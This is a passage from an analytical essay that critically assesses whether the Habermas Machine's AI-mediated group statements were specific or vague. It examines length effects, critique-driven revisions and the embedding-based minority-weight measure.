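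Tessler and colleagues found that a statement's length affected the members' rankings, endorsement ratings and quality ratings. When they controlled for length, in effect comparing statements of the same length, the HM's statements still received higher endorsement than the human mediators'.

The article makes this claim only for endorsement. It doesn't say whether the lead in quality or the 56% preference, which comes from the rankings, survives the same control. It also mentions no length control for the third-party ratings, though length should matter most for the rating of how clear and informative a statement is. A longer text has more room for information, and it may also look more informative than it is.

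Recent research gives good reason to worry that length affects how people judge AI text. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between pairs of answers from AI models, and the longer answer won 72% of the 999 decisive votes in which the lengths differed. People may also be unaware of how much they care about length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI responses with how they rated actual ones. Length carried the most weight in the ratings, although it wasn't included in the survey of people's priorities. When participants gave feedback in their own words, 24% asked at least once for something longer or more detailed, and 7% for something shorter or more concise. The 24% figure combines requests for length with requests for detail, which need to be separated here.

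Some of the apparent effect of length comes from other features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes on a French government-backed site for comparing AI models. It found that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold type, and that the effects of formatting, length and language on votes overlapped a good deal. In *RSI Arena*, list items and bold type had larger weights than length when the researchers put all three into one model. A group statement of about a hundred words has less room for formatting than a chatbot's answer, so the 72% figure may not apply to it.

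Choosing the longer text isn't always a mistake. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared AI outputs of deliberately different quality, and the longer output was the better one 99.3% of the time. The human judges picked the better one in only 66.9% of cases, so they would have been right more often if they had always chosen the longer one. According to the paper, a longer output may contain more useful analysis. So if the HM's 21 extra words contained real commitments, comparing statements of equal length would remove part of the difference one wants to measure.

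Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to separate padding from content. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness) became stronger while the rest stayed much the same. For each feature, they collected human preferences on 100 pairs of answers, with three judgements per pair. Averaged over the five features, people's preferences had a slight negative correlation with the exaggerated feature (−0.12). People seem to like long answers partly because they usually contain more, and to be less easily won over by padding.

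The same experiment is less reassuring about reward models, the type of model that chose the HM's statements. Their preferences correlated positively with the exaggerated features (+0.36), and on the vagueness pairs they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues use "vagueness" to mean many broad claims in place of a few concrete ones, which is closer to a lack of specificity than to blurred boundaries. They suggest that vague claims may not be penalized in training data because they are harder to prove wrong.

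If the HM's reward model had the same weakness, it would have rejected specific drafts that the members would have liked better. There are reasons to doubt that it had this weakness. The four reward models in the experiment were trained on general preference data, and the vagueness test used scientific questions, where a vague answer is plainly bad. The HM's reward model was trained on rankings of group statements by people doing the same task. It could still have mistakenly favored vague drafts, but the comparison with human mediators can't show whether it did, because the groups in that experiment saw only the HM's chosen statement and not the 15 drafts it rejected.

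Length may also have affected the mediators' statements, because the researchers encouraged them to write more than they otherwise would have. Mediators who had already said what they thought the group agreed on may well have filled the extra space with remarks about strong feelings on both sides. Their statements would then have been less informative for their length than what they would have written without encouragement, which would have tilted the comparison in the HM's favor.

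### The mediators had a reason to be vague too

If the third-party ratings are right and the HM's statements did contain more than the mediators', this would show only that the HM was less vague than a particular group of people who had a financial reason to be vague.

A mediator earned the bonus when the group preferred their statement. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a report on an AI-supported dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, notes that diverse groups find it easier to agree on "anodyne or abstract statements" than on concrete ones. A mediator who noticed this could have left out the details that divided the group. The HM's training gave it a similar incentive, and neither the HM nor the mediators were directly rewarded for being specific.

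A human mediator had only one rival statement to beat in each round, so the incentive was similar to that in the HM's own election, where vagueness helped mainly when group members wanted different specific things.

We can learn little from the comparison about how specific the HM's statements were in absolute terms. Suppose a question has ten details to settle, such as dates, exceptions and who pays. The HM's statements might settle eight of them on average and the mediators' seven, or the HM's might settle two and the mediators' one. In either case, raters might find the HM's statements more informative, and members might prefer them 56% of the time. But in the first case the statements would be useful to an organiser drafting a policy, while in the second they would be nearly useless.

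Bakker and colleagues compared statements from the HM's predecessor with the best of the opinions that participants had written. Unlike the mediators, those participants were giving their own views and had no particular reason to please the rest of the group. People preferred the AI's statements more than 65% of the time, compared with 56% for the HM against mediators. One would expect this difference if writing for the group's approval wins votes, but the systems and procedures also differed, so the two figures are only loosely comparable. They also can't show whether the writers who aimed for approval got it by being vague or by finding a real compromise.

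The experiment also lacked one pressure against vagueness, because nobody had to act on the statements. If a mediator settles a dispute between a landlord and a tenant with a phrase like "within a reasonable time", the two may be back a month later, disagreeing about what is reasonable. People who expect to live with an agreement therefore have a reason to ask what it means before they sign. Members of the experimental groups could endorse "mature 16-year-olds should have the vote" and move on to the next question without settling who counts as mature.

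### Only initial statements were in the comparison

The human mediator experiment had no critique phase, so all of its results, including the 56% preference, the odds ratios and the third-party ratings, apply to initial statements, which the HM wrote from the members' opinions alone. Groups in the other experiments usually preferred the HM's revised statements to its initial ones, but no experiment in the article compares the revised statements with human mediators' statements.

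The groups that compared the HM with human mediators never saw a revised statement. The example in the article's opening figure is a revised statement from the virtual citizens' assembly, so a reader could mistake it for the kind of text that people preferred to the mediators' work.

Revision could have changed the comparison in either direction. Members' criticism can give a writer reason to make an unclear statement more specific or to weaken one that goes too far. Human mediators might have used such criticism better than the HM did, particularly if they had misread someone's opinion the first time. They might also have struggled to satisfy five critics at once and chosen safer wording.

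## How did participants' critiques change the statements?

The HM wrote a revised statement using the members' opinions, the winning initial statement and the members' critiques. Groups usually preferred the revised statement, perhaps because the critiques led the HM to add detail or leave things out.

### What members wrote

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, print a few of the real critiques. They trained language models to imitate such critiques, using data from the same project, and give these as examples:

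- On a tax on wealth above £10 million, one participant agreed that there should be a tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe.
- On the same tax, another was happy with the group statement and thought "1% seems a fair figure".
- On making children pass a test before they leave primary school, a participant agreed "one hundred per cent" with the statement and repeated that schools should monitor and help pupils instead.
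- On spending more on science, a participant totally agreed and added that science could help with current problems.

All four critiques begin with approval. Only the first asks for a limit on what the group proposed, and it doesn't name a tax rate. The second mentions a rate of 1%, but the participant's own opinion hadn't mentioned a rate, so the figure probably came from the draft statement. If so, at least one draft was quite specific before anyone criticised it.

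Jarrett and colleagues also print a draft that calls for more science spending because research would lead to better technology and medical discoveries. The draft takes a side, but it doesn't give a sum or specify which research should get the money. A critique that only expresses agreement gives the HM no basis for adding either.

Four critiques are too few to show what most people wrote. The output of one imitation model, trained on thousands of human critiques, is weak further evidence. Its critique of the wealth tax statement agreed with the statement and praised how well it "captures the nuances of the issue". Such models tend to reproduce what is common in their training data, so stock approval was probably common.

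The critiques were also input to the reward model, so they could improve the winning statement by making the model's predictions more accurate, even if no draft included anyone's suggestion. For example, a member whose opinion hadn't mentioned council elections might comment on them in a critique if the initial statement mentioned them.

This only helps with details that the initial statement had already raised. If that statement was vague, a member had to supply the missing detail unprompted. The other members never saw that critique, so they would first see the detail in the revised statement. They could rank the revised statement but not comment on it, because the process ended after one round of critiques.

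### How much better people liked the revised statements

Members chose the revised statement over the winning initial statement 68% of the time in the first main experiment (confidence interval 66 to 71), 64% in the second (62 to 66) and 66% in the third (64 to 69). The preference was still significant when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The virtual citizens' assembly also preferred the revised statements.

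Participants may have preferred the revised statement even if it was no better, because it always came after they had spent a few minutes explaining what was wrong with the first one. People tend to value things more when they have put effort into them, which psychologists call effort justification.

The critique exclusion experiment dealt with this by having all 245 participants, in 50 groups, write critiques, so the effort was the same for both kinds of statement. Participants then rated and ranked statements the HM had generated with the critiques alongside statements it had generated without them. The groups ranked the statements generated with critiques higher, and the result remained significant after the researchers controlled for length (b = 0.34, standard error 0.12).

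The meaning of a coefficient of 0.34 depends on the model behind it. If it came from a logistic regression on pairs of statements, like the one for the comparison with human mediators, participants would have had about a 58% chance of preferring the statement that used the critiques, with a confidence interval from roughly 53% to 64%. This is lower than the 64% to 68% in the main experiments, so timing and effort may explain some of the original preference. The gap isn't a good measure of how much, because a final choice between two winners differs from a ranking of several candidates.

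The revised statements may also have had an advantage besides the critiques. The article's caption for this result calls the comparison statement an "initial statement", which suggests that the HM wrote it from the opinions alone. If so, the HM could build only the revised statements on a draft that had already won the group's vote. Giving the HM that draft without the critiques would separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the draft.

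Still, this is good evidence that people liked the statements better because of what the HM received at the revision step, and the critiques were the main new input. It is not evidence that the statements became more specific, since participants only ranked and rated them, and nobody counted what the statements ruled out. Controlling for length doesn't solve this problem, because a revision can replace a commitment with polite wording of the same length.

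In the survey at the end of each round, participants chose the final group opinion as the best expression of their current view in 66.6% of rounds, and their own original opinion in 33.3%. This is some evidence that the final statements were specific, because people would probably prefer a paragraph they had written to explain their view over a platitude. But they might well prefer a polished general statement to a paragraph they had written in five minutes. The article's text gives no matching figure for initial statements, so the survey result can't show whether the critiques made a difference.

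### Four ways to answer one critique

The HM could respond to the same objection in several ways, with different effects on specificity. Suppose an initial statement reads "Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in every election and to stand for Parliament," and one member objects that a 16-year-old MP would miss out on an education. The statements below are all invented.

| What the revision does | Revised statement | Effect on specificity |
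|---|---|---|
| Adds a concrete provision | "Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in every election and to stand for Parliament, which should pay for a tutor for any MP under 18." | More specific, because it also rules out leaving young MPs without a tutor |
| Adds a condition | "Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in every election, and to stand for Parliament if they have finished their GCSEs." | Depends on how one reads "if" |
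| Reports the dissent | "Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in every election and to stand for Parliament, though one of us thinks an MP should be older." | Unchanged on policy, more specific about the group's opinions |
| Deletes the disputed claim | "Sixteen-year-olds should be able to vote in every election." | Less specific, because it allows any minimum age for MPs |

The condition about GCSEs, the exams that most pupils in England take at about 16, can be read in two ways. Read literally, the revised statement lets people with GCSEs stand and leaves the rest undecided. The initial statement entailed that and more, so the revision is weaker. But many readers would take "if" to mean "only if", and then the revised statement bars 16-year-olds who haven't finished their exams. On that reading, it rules out letting all 16-year-olds stand, which the initial statement required. Each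 statement then excludes something that the other allows, so the definition of specificity can't rank them.

A condition can also make a statement vaguer, as "if they are ready for it" would here. The participant's request for a wealth tax that wasn't too severe would have much the same effect, unless the HM turned it into a specific tax rate.

Reporting dissent leaves a statement's policy content unchanged only if the statement keeps the group's recommendation. "Four of us would let 16-year-olds stand for Parliament and one would not" gives the members' views exactly but no longer commits the group to anything. The HM's task was to find common ground, which may have discouraged such statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a prompt could instead ask the system to highlight where people disagree.

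Any of these four revisions might please the member who objected. Deletion would probably please that member most, and it could easily win the vote if the others didn't much care about the age of MPs. If three of the others were keen on young MPs, they could outvote the critic and keep the claim, perhaps with a condition or a note of dissent. Any of these outcomes could produce higher rankings after the critique phase.

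To find out which kind of revision took place, one would have to compare each critique with the revised text. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports that the system's critics similarly want participants to be able to trace how a mediator has represented their contributions.

### Did ambiguous statements win more approval?

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) looked at whether people in the virtual citizens' assembly tended to approve of vaguer statements. Such a tendency would be a reason to suspect that the revisions succeeded by deleting things. They used 612 winning statements, initial and revised, from 307 rounds on eight of the assembly's nine questions.

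Their measure uses cases, which are concrete situations a statement might apply to. For each case, a set of raters judges whether the statement permits it and whether the statement prohibits it. The ambiguity score is high when raters disagree, and also when individual raters can't say that the statement either permits or prohibits the case. For the assembly, a language model invented the cases and acted as the raters.

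In groups whose members had started on both sides of the question, Dong and colleagues found that the share of people who strongly agreed with the statement fell as ambiguity rose. Neutral and mildly favourable answers made up most of the difference, and the share who disagreed changed only modestly. More ambiguous statements seem to have lost some strong supporters without winning over opponents.

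This makes it somewhat less likely that the revised statements became popular by becoming vaguer, but the finding is a correlation across groups and doesn't account for length. The only check of the simulated raters against human raters used 20 policies on speech at American universities, not the HM's statements, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48. The analysis also ranks initial and revised statements together, so it can't show whether the critiques made the statements more or less specific. The measure would register the deletion in the table above only if some of the cases were about 16-year-old MPs.

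### How far could one critique move the text?

Jarrett and colleagues have more direct evidence that the critiques affected what the HM wrote. They replaced human critiques with ones written by a language model, had the mediator revise the statement using them, and used a second, much larger model to compare the result with the statement based on the human critiques.

The worst substitutes came from a small model untrained for the task. Its critiques were often beside the point. On the wealth tax, for example, it wrote that the government's reasons were unclear. When one randomly chosen member's critique was replaced with one of these, the new statement's win rate was 13% below the ceiling, the rate for comparing the original statement with itself. When all the group's critiques were replaced, it was 30% below. So the text depended on the critiques, but one strange critique among several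 sensible ones had a fairly small effect. The researchers attribute that small effect to their earlier observation that the mediator "disregards outlier critiques".

A concrete new provision, such as a tutor for young MPs, often comes from only one member, so a mediator that follows what the critiques have in common will leave it out. Members are more likely to share a general worry, such as that the statement goes too far.

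The evidence does not show that the HM ignored lone voices. In the same experiment, the researchers used another model to predict how far members whose critiques had been replaced would agree with the revised statement. When the replacement came from an untrained model, predicted agreement fell significantly, even if only one member's critique was replaced. Tessler and colleagues also estimated that the minority's weight rose after the critique phase. Some outlier critiques may also be irrelevant or mistaken, and a good mediator should give those little weight.

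### The compulsory-voting session

The article's supplement contains examples of whole sessions. *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes one in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. The four candidate statements in each phase came from four versions of the system: the full HM, one without the simulated election, one without fine-tuning, and one with neither.

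According to the explainer, the full HM wrote the winning initial statement. The statement acknowledged some possible benefits of compulsory voting but mainly opposed it. It also proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, a compromise that no participant had suggested.

If that is right, the HM could add a proposal that no participant had asked for in a critique. The statement is specific in rejecting compulsory voting, which is a definite policy. Its proposal to invest is less specific than it seems. It rules out doing nothing, but it is compatible with advertising, weekend elections or free buses to the polling station, at almost any cost, so people who disagree about all of these could sign it. As the explainer describes it, the statement takes a clear side on the main question and leaves the details open, which is the pattern the HM's voting rule should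 favour.

The critiques had little visible effect. The explainer reports that the revised statements were all very similar to the initial winner, "changing only minor details". A minor edit can still change a commitment. For example, a statement that replaces "should invest" with "could invest" no longer calls on the government to invest. But there is no sign that any of the four kinds of revision happened on a large scale.

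This session is a poor test of how the HM used critiques, for two reasons. The winning revised statement came from the version without the simulated election, so it doesn't show what the full system would have chosen. (If other sessions in the main experiments mixed versions in the same way, some of the revised winners behind the 64% to 68% preferences also came from partial systems.) More importantly, Participant 1, who still disagreed with the majority at the end, had dropped out of the critique phase. It is not surprising that the revisions were small when the person with the most reason to object wrote no critique.

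Dong and colleagues quote the opening of another group statement, from the virtual citizens' assembly, on whether to reduce the number of people in prison. It supports a reduction, argues that prison can harm prisoners without helping anyone else, and calls for "increasing emphasis" on community-based punishment and rehabilitation. This rules out imprisoning more people, but it doesn't specify how far the prison population should fall or which offenders should stay out of prison, and even a small shift could count as "increasing emphasis". The opening alone doesn't show whether a critique influenced the wording.

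The statements in these two examples mostly take a side and leave the details open, while the wealth tax draft is more specific, with its apparent 1% rate. We can't tell from these three examples how often the HM wrote either kind of statement, or how often a critique made a statement more specific. The three main experiments alone had 1,047 rounds, and researchers usually pick examples because they are readable or illustrate a point. Even a session picked at random would be weak evidence, because if only one session in five ended with trivial revisions, there would still be a 20% chance of picking one of them.

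## What does the reported minority weight show, and what does it miss?

To test whether the HM's statements represented minorities fairly, Tessler and colleagues estimated a "minority weight", which is how far the statements leaned towards the members on the less popular side of each question. It was 0.29 for initial statements and 0.36 for revised ones, and on this basis the article's summary says that the HM "demonstrably incorporated minority critiques". The weight is calculated from the text of the statements rather than from anyone's ratings, but it measures only where each text falls between "yes" and "no", not what else the text contains.

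### Placing a text between yes and no

The method starts with a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The researchers used an encoder from the *Sentence-T5* family, which Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021) built from the T5 language model. It produces 768 numbers for each text, so each text is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

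For each question, the researchers encoded a "yes" sentence and a "no" sentence. In the article's example about taxes, the first is "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes." The second opens with "No, I disagree" and rejects the same proposal in otherwise matching words. The line between these two points is the position axis. To score an opinion or a group statement, one drops a perpendicular from its point to the line and sees where it lands. With $E(x)$ as the embedding of text $x$, the position score is

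$$p(x)=\frac{\big(E(x)-E(\text{no})\big)\cdot\big(E(\text{yes})-E(\text{no})\big)}{\lVert E(\text{yes})-E(\text{no})\rVert^2}$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The article describes the projection in words, and this is the standard formula for it, scaled so that the "no" sentence scores 0 and the "yes" sentence scores 1. A text can score below 0 or above 1.

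The part of the embedding that doesn't lie along the line is the residual:

$$r(x)=E(x)-E(\text{no})-p(x)\,\big(E(\text{yes})-E(\text{no})\big)$$

The position score is one number, and the residual covers the other 767 dimensions. The minority weight uses only the position score.

### From position scores to a minority weight

Members rated the position statement on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and those on the less popular side of neutral count as the minority. Somebody who somewhat disagrees counts the same as somebody who strongly disagrees. The measure applies only to the 803 of the 1,047 rounds in which the members started out divided.

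The researchers then modelled each group statement's score as a weighted average of the members' scores:

$$p(\text{statement})\approx\sum_i w_i\,p(\text{opinion}_i),\qquad w_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The weights come from regressions over many rounds, run separately for each kind of split (one dissenter among five, two among five, and so on). The minority weight is the sum of the minority members' weights, averaged over the kinds of split.

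Suppose the majority's opinions on votes at 16 average 0.8 and the minority's average 0.2. A statement with minority weight $w$ then scores

$$0.8\,(1-w)+0.2\,w=0.8-0.6\,w$$

The score is 0.626 with the initial weight of 0.29, and 0.584 with the revised weight of 0.36. The revision moved the statement 0.042 towards "no", or 7% of the distance between the two camps.

The minority made up 29% of the group on average, so the initial statements weighted its members in proportion to their numbers, and the revised statements gave them about a quarter more weight. The article reports a standard error of 0.03 and a t value of 2.64 for the revised weight of 0.36. A comparison with zero would give a t value of about 12, so the reported one presumably compares the weight with the minority's share. A rough 95% confidence interval for the weight is 0.30 to 0.42. The revised statements therefore probably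 did give the minority more weight than its share of the group, but the excess could be anywhere between one and thirteen percentage points.

### Do position scores track people's positions?

Tessler and colleagues checked the scores against the ratings that members gave before deliberating. The correlation between a member's rating and the position score of that member's written opinion was 0.64, so the two share 41% of their variation (0.64 squared). Some of the mismatch comes from the ratings and opinions themselves, because a seven-point scale is coarse and a firm supporter may spend most of a short paragraph conceding points to the other side. A correlation of this size is good evidence that the line is related to stance.

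The check covers only members' opinions, though, and nobody rated where the group statements stood on the scale. Members' opinions are mostly short first-person arguments for one side. Group statements are about twice as long and often mention both sides, so the encoder may place them less accurately.

The article also reports that 96% of group statements scored within the range of their own members' opinions, and presents this as a sign of compromise. If the HM had merely written a sixth opinion like the other five, each statement would have had a four in six chance of being neither the highest nor the lowest, so about 67% would have fallen within the range. The HM's statements were clearly more central than that. However, a fair compromise and a refusal to take sides would both score in the middle, so this result can't distinguish them.

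### Random scores would also look fair

The match between the initial weight and the minority's share is less impressive than it looks, because the regression would produce the same match with a useless encoder. Suppose the encoder gave each of the five opinions a random score, with the same average and the same spread $\sigma$. The regression would still choose weights that add up to one and keep the prediction error small. Random scores add $\sigma^2\sum_i w_i^2$ to the squared error, and this sum is smallest when every weight is one fifth. A minority of two would then receive a weight of exactly 0.4, which is its share of the group.

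The correlation of 0.64 shows that the real scores aren't random, but they are noisy. This noise pulls the estimated weight from its true value towards the minority's share, which makes moderate departures from proportional treatment hard to detect. The article's phrase for the initial statements, "exactly in proportion", is therefore stronger than the data support.

If the noise is random, it would also have pulled the estimate for the revised statements back towards 0.29, so the true shift was probably larger than the reported one. A systematic error, such as consistently scoring cautious wording as partial disagreement, is a more serious worry.

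### Two ways to move from 0.626 to 0.584

In the example, the critique phase lowers the statement's score by 0.042. Take an invented initial statement, "The voting age should be 16 in every election," and a minority whose main worry is that 16-year-olds don't know enough about politics. Either of these revisions could produce the shift:

- "The voting age should be 16 in every election, once schools have taught every pupil how Parliament works."
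- "On the whole, we lean towards a voting age of 16."

The first includes something the minority asked for, and it rules out votes at 16 without lessons, which the initial statement allowed. The second only weakens the majority's claim. Nobody in the minority asked for the words "on the whole", and they do nothing for a minority member who wanted lessons.

Only a modest weakening is needed. If a text that takes no position scores 0.5, the initial statement is 0.126 above neutral, and moving it a third of the way towards neutral lowers its score by 0.042. A revision that included none of the minority's demands but made the statement a third less committed would raise the minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36.

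A statement that scores 0.5 has a minority weight of 0.5, which is more than any minority's share of a group of five. "There are good arguments on both sides" would thus count as generous to a lone dissenter, even though it gives that person none of what they wanted. Quite different statements could also score 0.5. The table assumes that the encoder would place each of these invented statements halfway between yes and no, and uses the same four voting-age policies as before.

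| Invented statement, assumed to score 0.5 | Policies it rules out |
|---|---|
| "There are good arguments on both sides." | None |
| "The voting age should be 16 for council elections and 18 for all others, from next May." | The other three, and any later start |
| "Three of us want 16 in every election and two of us want to keep 18." | None, though it rules out every other split of opinion in the group |

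*The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) reports a similar problem. In that study, several raters placed political actors on numerical scales. They split into two clusters over an actor's stance towards a new regime, and averaging their ratings into a single number would have produced what the paper calls a "meaningless midpoint". The third statement in the table describes exactly this kind of split, which its position score would hide.

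Averaging over rounds also hides differences between them. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), which looks for ways to guarantee minorities some influence, points out that the influence Tessler and colleagues found is an empirical result that holds only on average. Under the assumptions of the example, an HM that wrote neutral platitudes in 58% of rounds and repeated the majority's view in the other 42% would also give the minority an average weight of 0.29. The average alone can't rule out this extreme case, although the statements quoted in the last section don't look like the work of such a system.

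The average minority weight is evidence that the HM was not neutral in nearly every statement, because the average should then have been near 0.5. The initial statements, at least, seem to have usually leaned towards the majority's answer. This fits the prediction, based on the voting rule, that the statements would take a side.

### What ends up in the residual

The other half of that prediction was that statements would stay vague about details. The minority weight is almost useless for testing this, because the two sentences that define the line differ only in their answer to the question. Adding a start date, a cost or an exception for council elections mostly moves a text in other directions, which are part of the residual.

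Different texts can have the same position score, as an example in two dimensions shows. If the "no" sentence is at (0, 0), the "yes" sentence is at (1, 0), and the second number represents everything else about a text, then a platitude at (0.5, 0.1) and a detailed compromise at (0.5, 0.9) both have a position score of 0.5. The real space has 768 dimensions, so texts with the same score can still differ in 767 dimensions.

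The residual also contains topic, tone, style and any reasons that don't bear on the answer, so a larger residual doesn't necessarily mean a more specific statement. For example, an anecdote about someone's first trip to a polling station would probably have a large residual but rule out nothing.

The definition of a minority has the same limitation. Suppose four members support letting 16-year-olds vote, but one of the four insists that this should apply only to council elections. The regression counts this person as part of the majority. If the HM drops the restriction, it overrides someone who was alone in the group on that point, but the minority weight need not fall. Many disagreements about the details of a policy are between people who gave the same answer to the main question.

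*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) instead measures representation by how well a summary covers each person's opinion. In a case study of summaries of 1,000 opinions, on tariff policy and on how AI changes people's lives, every model represented the opinions of self-described minority members less well than other people's. This doesn't contradict the HM's result, since the systems, group sizes and definitions of a minority were all different. But it shows that a finding about minorities can depend on the measure, because a statement can move towards "no" without mentioning any minority arguments, or report all of them and still firmly support "yes".

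Another of the researchers' results suggests that the rest of the text matters. They calculated the fraction of statements whose position score fell on the majority's side of the group's median opinion, and tested whether groups that saw more of these moved further towards the majority. They found no relationship (b = 0.058, standard error 0.07, P = 0.37). The researchers conclude that any movement towards the majority came from the contents of the statements and not from mere exposure to the majority's view. If so, this use of the position score didn't capture what persuaded people. But noise in the scores could have hidden a real relationship.

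### Do embeddings register negation, hedging and detail?

Everything so far assumes that the encoder places texts sensibly along the line. Research since the study gives some reason to doubt this, starting with how encoders handle the word "not".

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested several widely used encoders on pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. For pairs that people considered roughly equivalent, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its own negation than to the other sentence in about 52% of cases. Sentence-T5 was not among the encoders tested, but if it behaves similarly, the "yes" and "no" sentences lie close together. The position score is expressed in units of the distance between those two sentences, so the shorter that distance, the more a stray effect of wording can change a text's score. The researchers'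 choice of sentences may have reduced this problem a little, because "Yes, I agree" and "No, I disagree" add to the contrast.

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested a Sentence-T5 model in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They had a language model rewrite real opinions from online deliberations twice, first keeping the opinion but changing the wording, then reversing the opinion but keeping most of the wording. An encoder that responds to stance should place the original closer to the first version. Sentence-T5-XL did so for 48.3% of 875 opinions, which is about chance, and the three other encoders in the comparison did far worse (6% to 27%). In one example, a remark about religion and politics was closer to a version that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place" than to a faithful paraphrase.

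This result doesn't transfer directly to the position score. Blair and colleagues compared whole embeddings, in which shared wording counts for a lot. The position score uses the difference between two sentences with nearly the same wording, so much of what they share cancels out. A later experiment in the same paper supports this kind of approach, because it showed that a simple projection could extract information about stance from the embeddings. Blair and colleagues left Sentence-T5-XL unchanged and used people's votes on each topic to learn which directions in its embedding space mattered for their preferences. With those directions alone, accuracy on the rewritten opinions rose to 81.1%.

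However, they needed more than one dimension. Accuracy rose as they added dimensions and levelled off at about 20. Tessler and colleagues used only one, a line they drew between two template sentences instead of learning it from votes. People's preferences among statements on one topic evidently vary in ways that a yes-no line doesn't capture, and some of that variation may well be in their support for particular conditions or exceptions.

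Hedging raises a different problem. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, first with a standard encoder, MPNet, and then with a version they had trained on examples of negation and hedging. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Claim made in the other sentence | Similarity, standard encoder | Similarity, after the extra training |
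|---|---|---|
| Flat denial: global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Doubt: the evidence is too thin to call it real | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Emphatic agreement: it is undoubtedly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The standard encoder put the flat denial closer to the original sentence than it put the emphatic agreement. With such an encoder, we can't predict which way a hedge would move a group statement. The retrained version gets the order right and puts the sentence that expresses doubt between agreement and denial. That is a sensible place for it, but a compromise would go there too. A better encoder would therefore make the position score more accurate without making it better at separating a cautious statement from a detailed one. Truong and colleagues also note that the benchmarks they used have no explicit measure of hedging, so we can't tell much from their averages about how well the training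 worked for hedging.

Some researchers have looked for detail in embeddings, but not along a line between yes and no. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) looks for a direction inside language models that separates concrete from abstract uses of words. *Uncovering Visual-Semantic Psycholinguistic Properties from the Distributional Structure of Text Embedding Space* (2025) proposes that concreteness shows in how tightly texts cluster around a word, not in the word's own position. *Granuscore* (2026) uses embeddings to measure granularity, which is how narrow or broad a text's categories are ("council elections" is narrower than "elections"). It treats granularity as separate from specificity, because a sentence can gain descriptive detail while its categories stay the same.

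None of these properties is quite the same as specificity in the sense of ruling things out. For example, "We owe it to every child with a schoolbag and every grandmother at a bus stop to get this right" is full of concrete nouns but compatible with any voting age. Still, this work suggests that embeddings may contain information about detail, which the minority weight doesn't use.

### The researchers' defence and their later caveat

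Tessler and colleagues considered whether the shift in minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36 could occur without the HM finding anything that suited both sides. The initial statement might please the majority, and the HM might then simply move towards the minority when it complained. They reply that groups preferred the revised statements, including in the critique exclusion experiment, which suggests "meaningful common ground".

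The voting results partly support this reply. About 66% of final choices in the main experiments went to the revised statement. Even if every member of a 29% minority chose it, roughly 52% of the majority must have chosen it too. (This is approximate because the 66% includes rounds with no minority.) So the shift towards the minority didn't generally drive the majority away. But majority members might be equally content with a new condition that answers a fair objection and with a softer version of the original claim, so their preference doesn't show which one the HM wrote.

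The claim that the HM incorporated minority critiques also goes beyond what the weight measures. The regression relates each statement to the opinions that members wrote at the start, not to their critiques. A higher weight shows that revised statements were closer to what the minority originally thought. It is reasonable to suppose that the critiques caused this, but the weight can't show that the text included any particular request. The third-party raters, who judged only initial statements, detected no difference between the HM and human mediators in whether they included the minority's view.

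The article mentions supplementary analyses of compromise, fairness and novelty, and notes that other encoders and other definitions of the axis are possible. Changing the encoder would test whether the 0.36 depends on Sentence-T5, but any line between yes and no would still leave most details in the residual. In the article's main text, compromise and fairness concern where a statement lies between the members' positions. Novelty is closer to specificity, since a provision that nobody had suggested is new content. But a platitude that nobody had suggested would also be new, so a novelty score would need to be paired with some measure of commitment.

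In their later paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues proposed using the embedding analysis to check whether the HM's candidate statements cover the range of views in a group. They called the measure "imperfect" because common ground often involves new syntheses and framings that go beyond the sum of the initial opinions, and they asked for better ways to quantify perspectives.

The members' weights in the regression have to add up to one, so the model has no separate term for anything the Habermas Machine contributes. In the session on compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed investing in non-coercive ways to raise turnout, which no participant had suggested. The regression would still divide that statement's score among the five members.

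## What have critics said about the statements, and how have the authors answered?

Critics of the study have mostly objected to the procedure, not to the wording of the statements. They doubt that people who never meet are deliberating, or that agreement is the right goal. Their arguments draw on political theory and the HM's design, not on any measurement of how specific the statements were. The most direct warning about bland statements comes from the HM's designers, and it concerns groups much larger than the ones they tested.

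### Agreement as the goal

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, comes closest to calling the statements vague. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that by maximising agreement the HM "reduces deliberation to optimizing language". He asks whether participants understand and respect their opponents better, or whether the AI only finds them a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the real tension in place. Two people reach such a compromise if they both endorse "mature 16-year-olds should have the vote" but disagree about who is mature.

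Sætra asks whether the statements hide disputes, but he doesn't examine any of them to find out. His evidence is that the researchers didn't report how participants' attitudes to one another changed.

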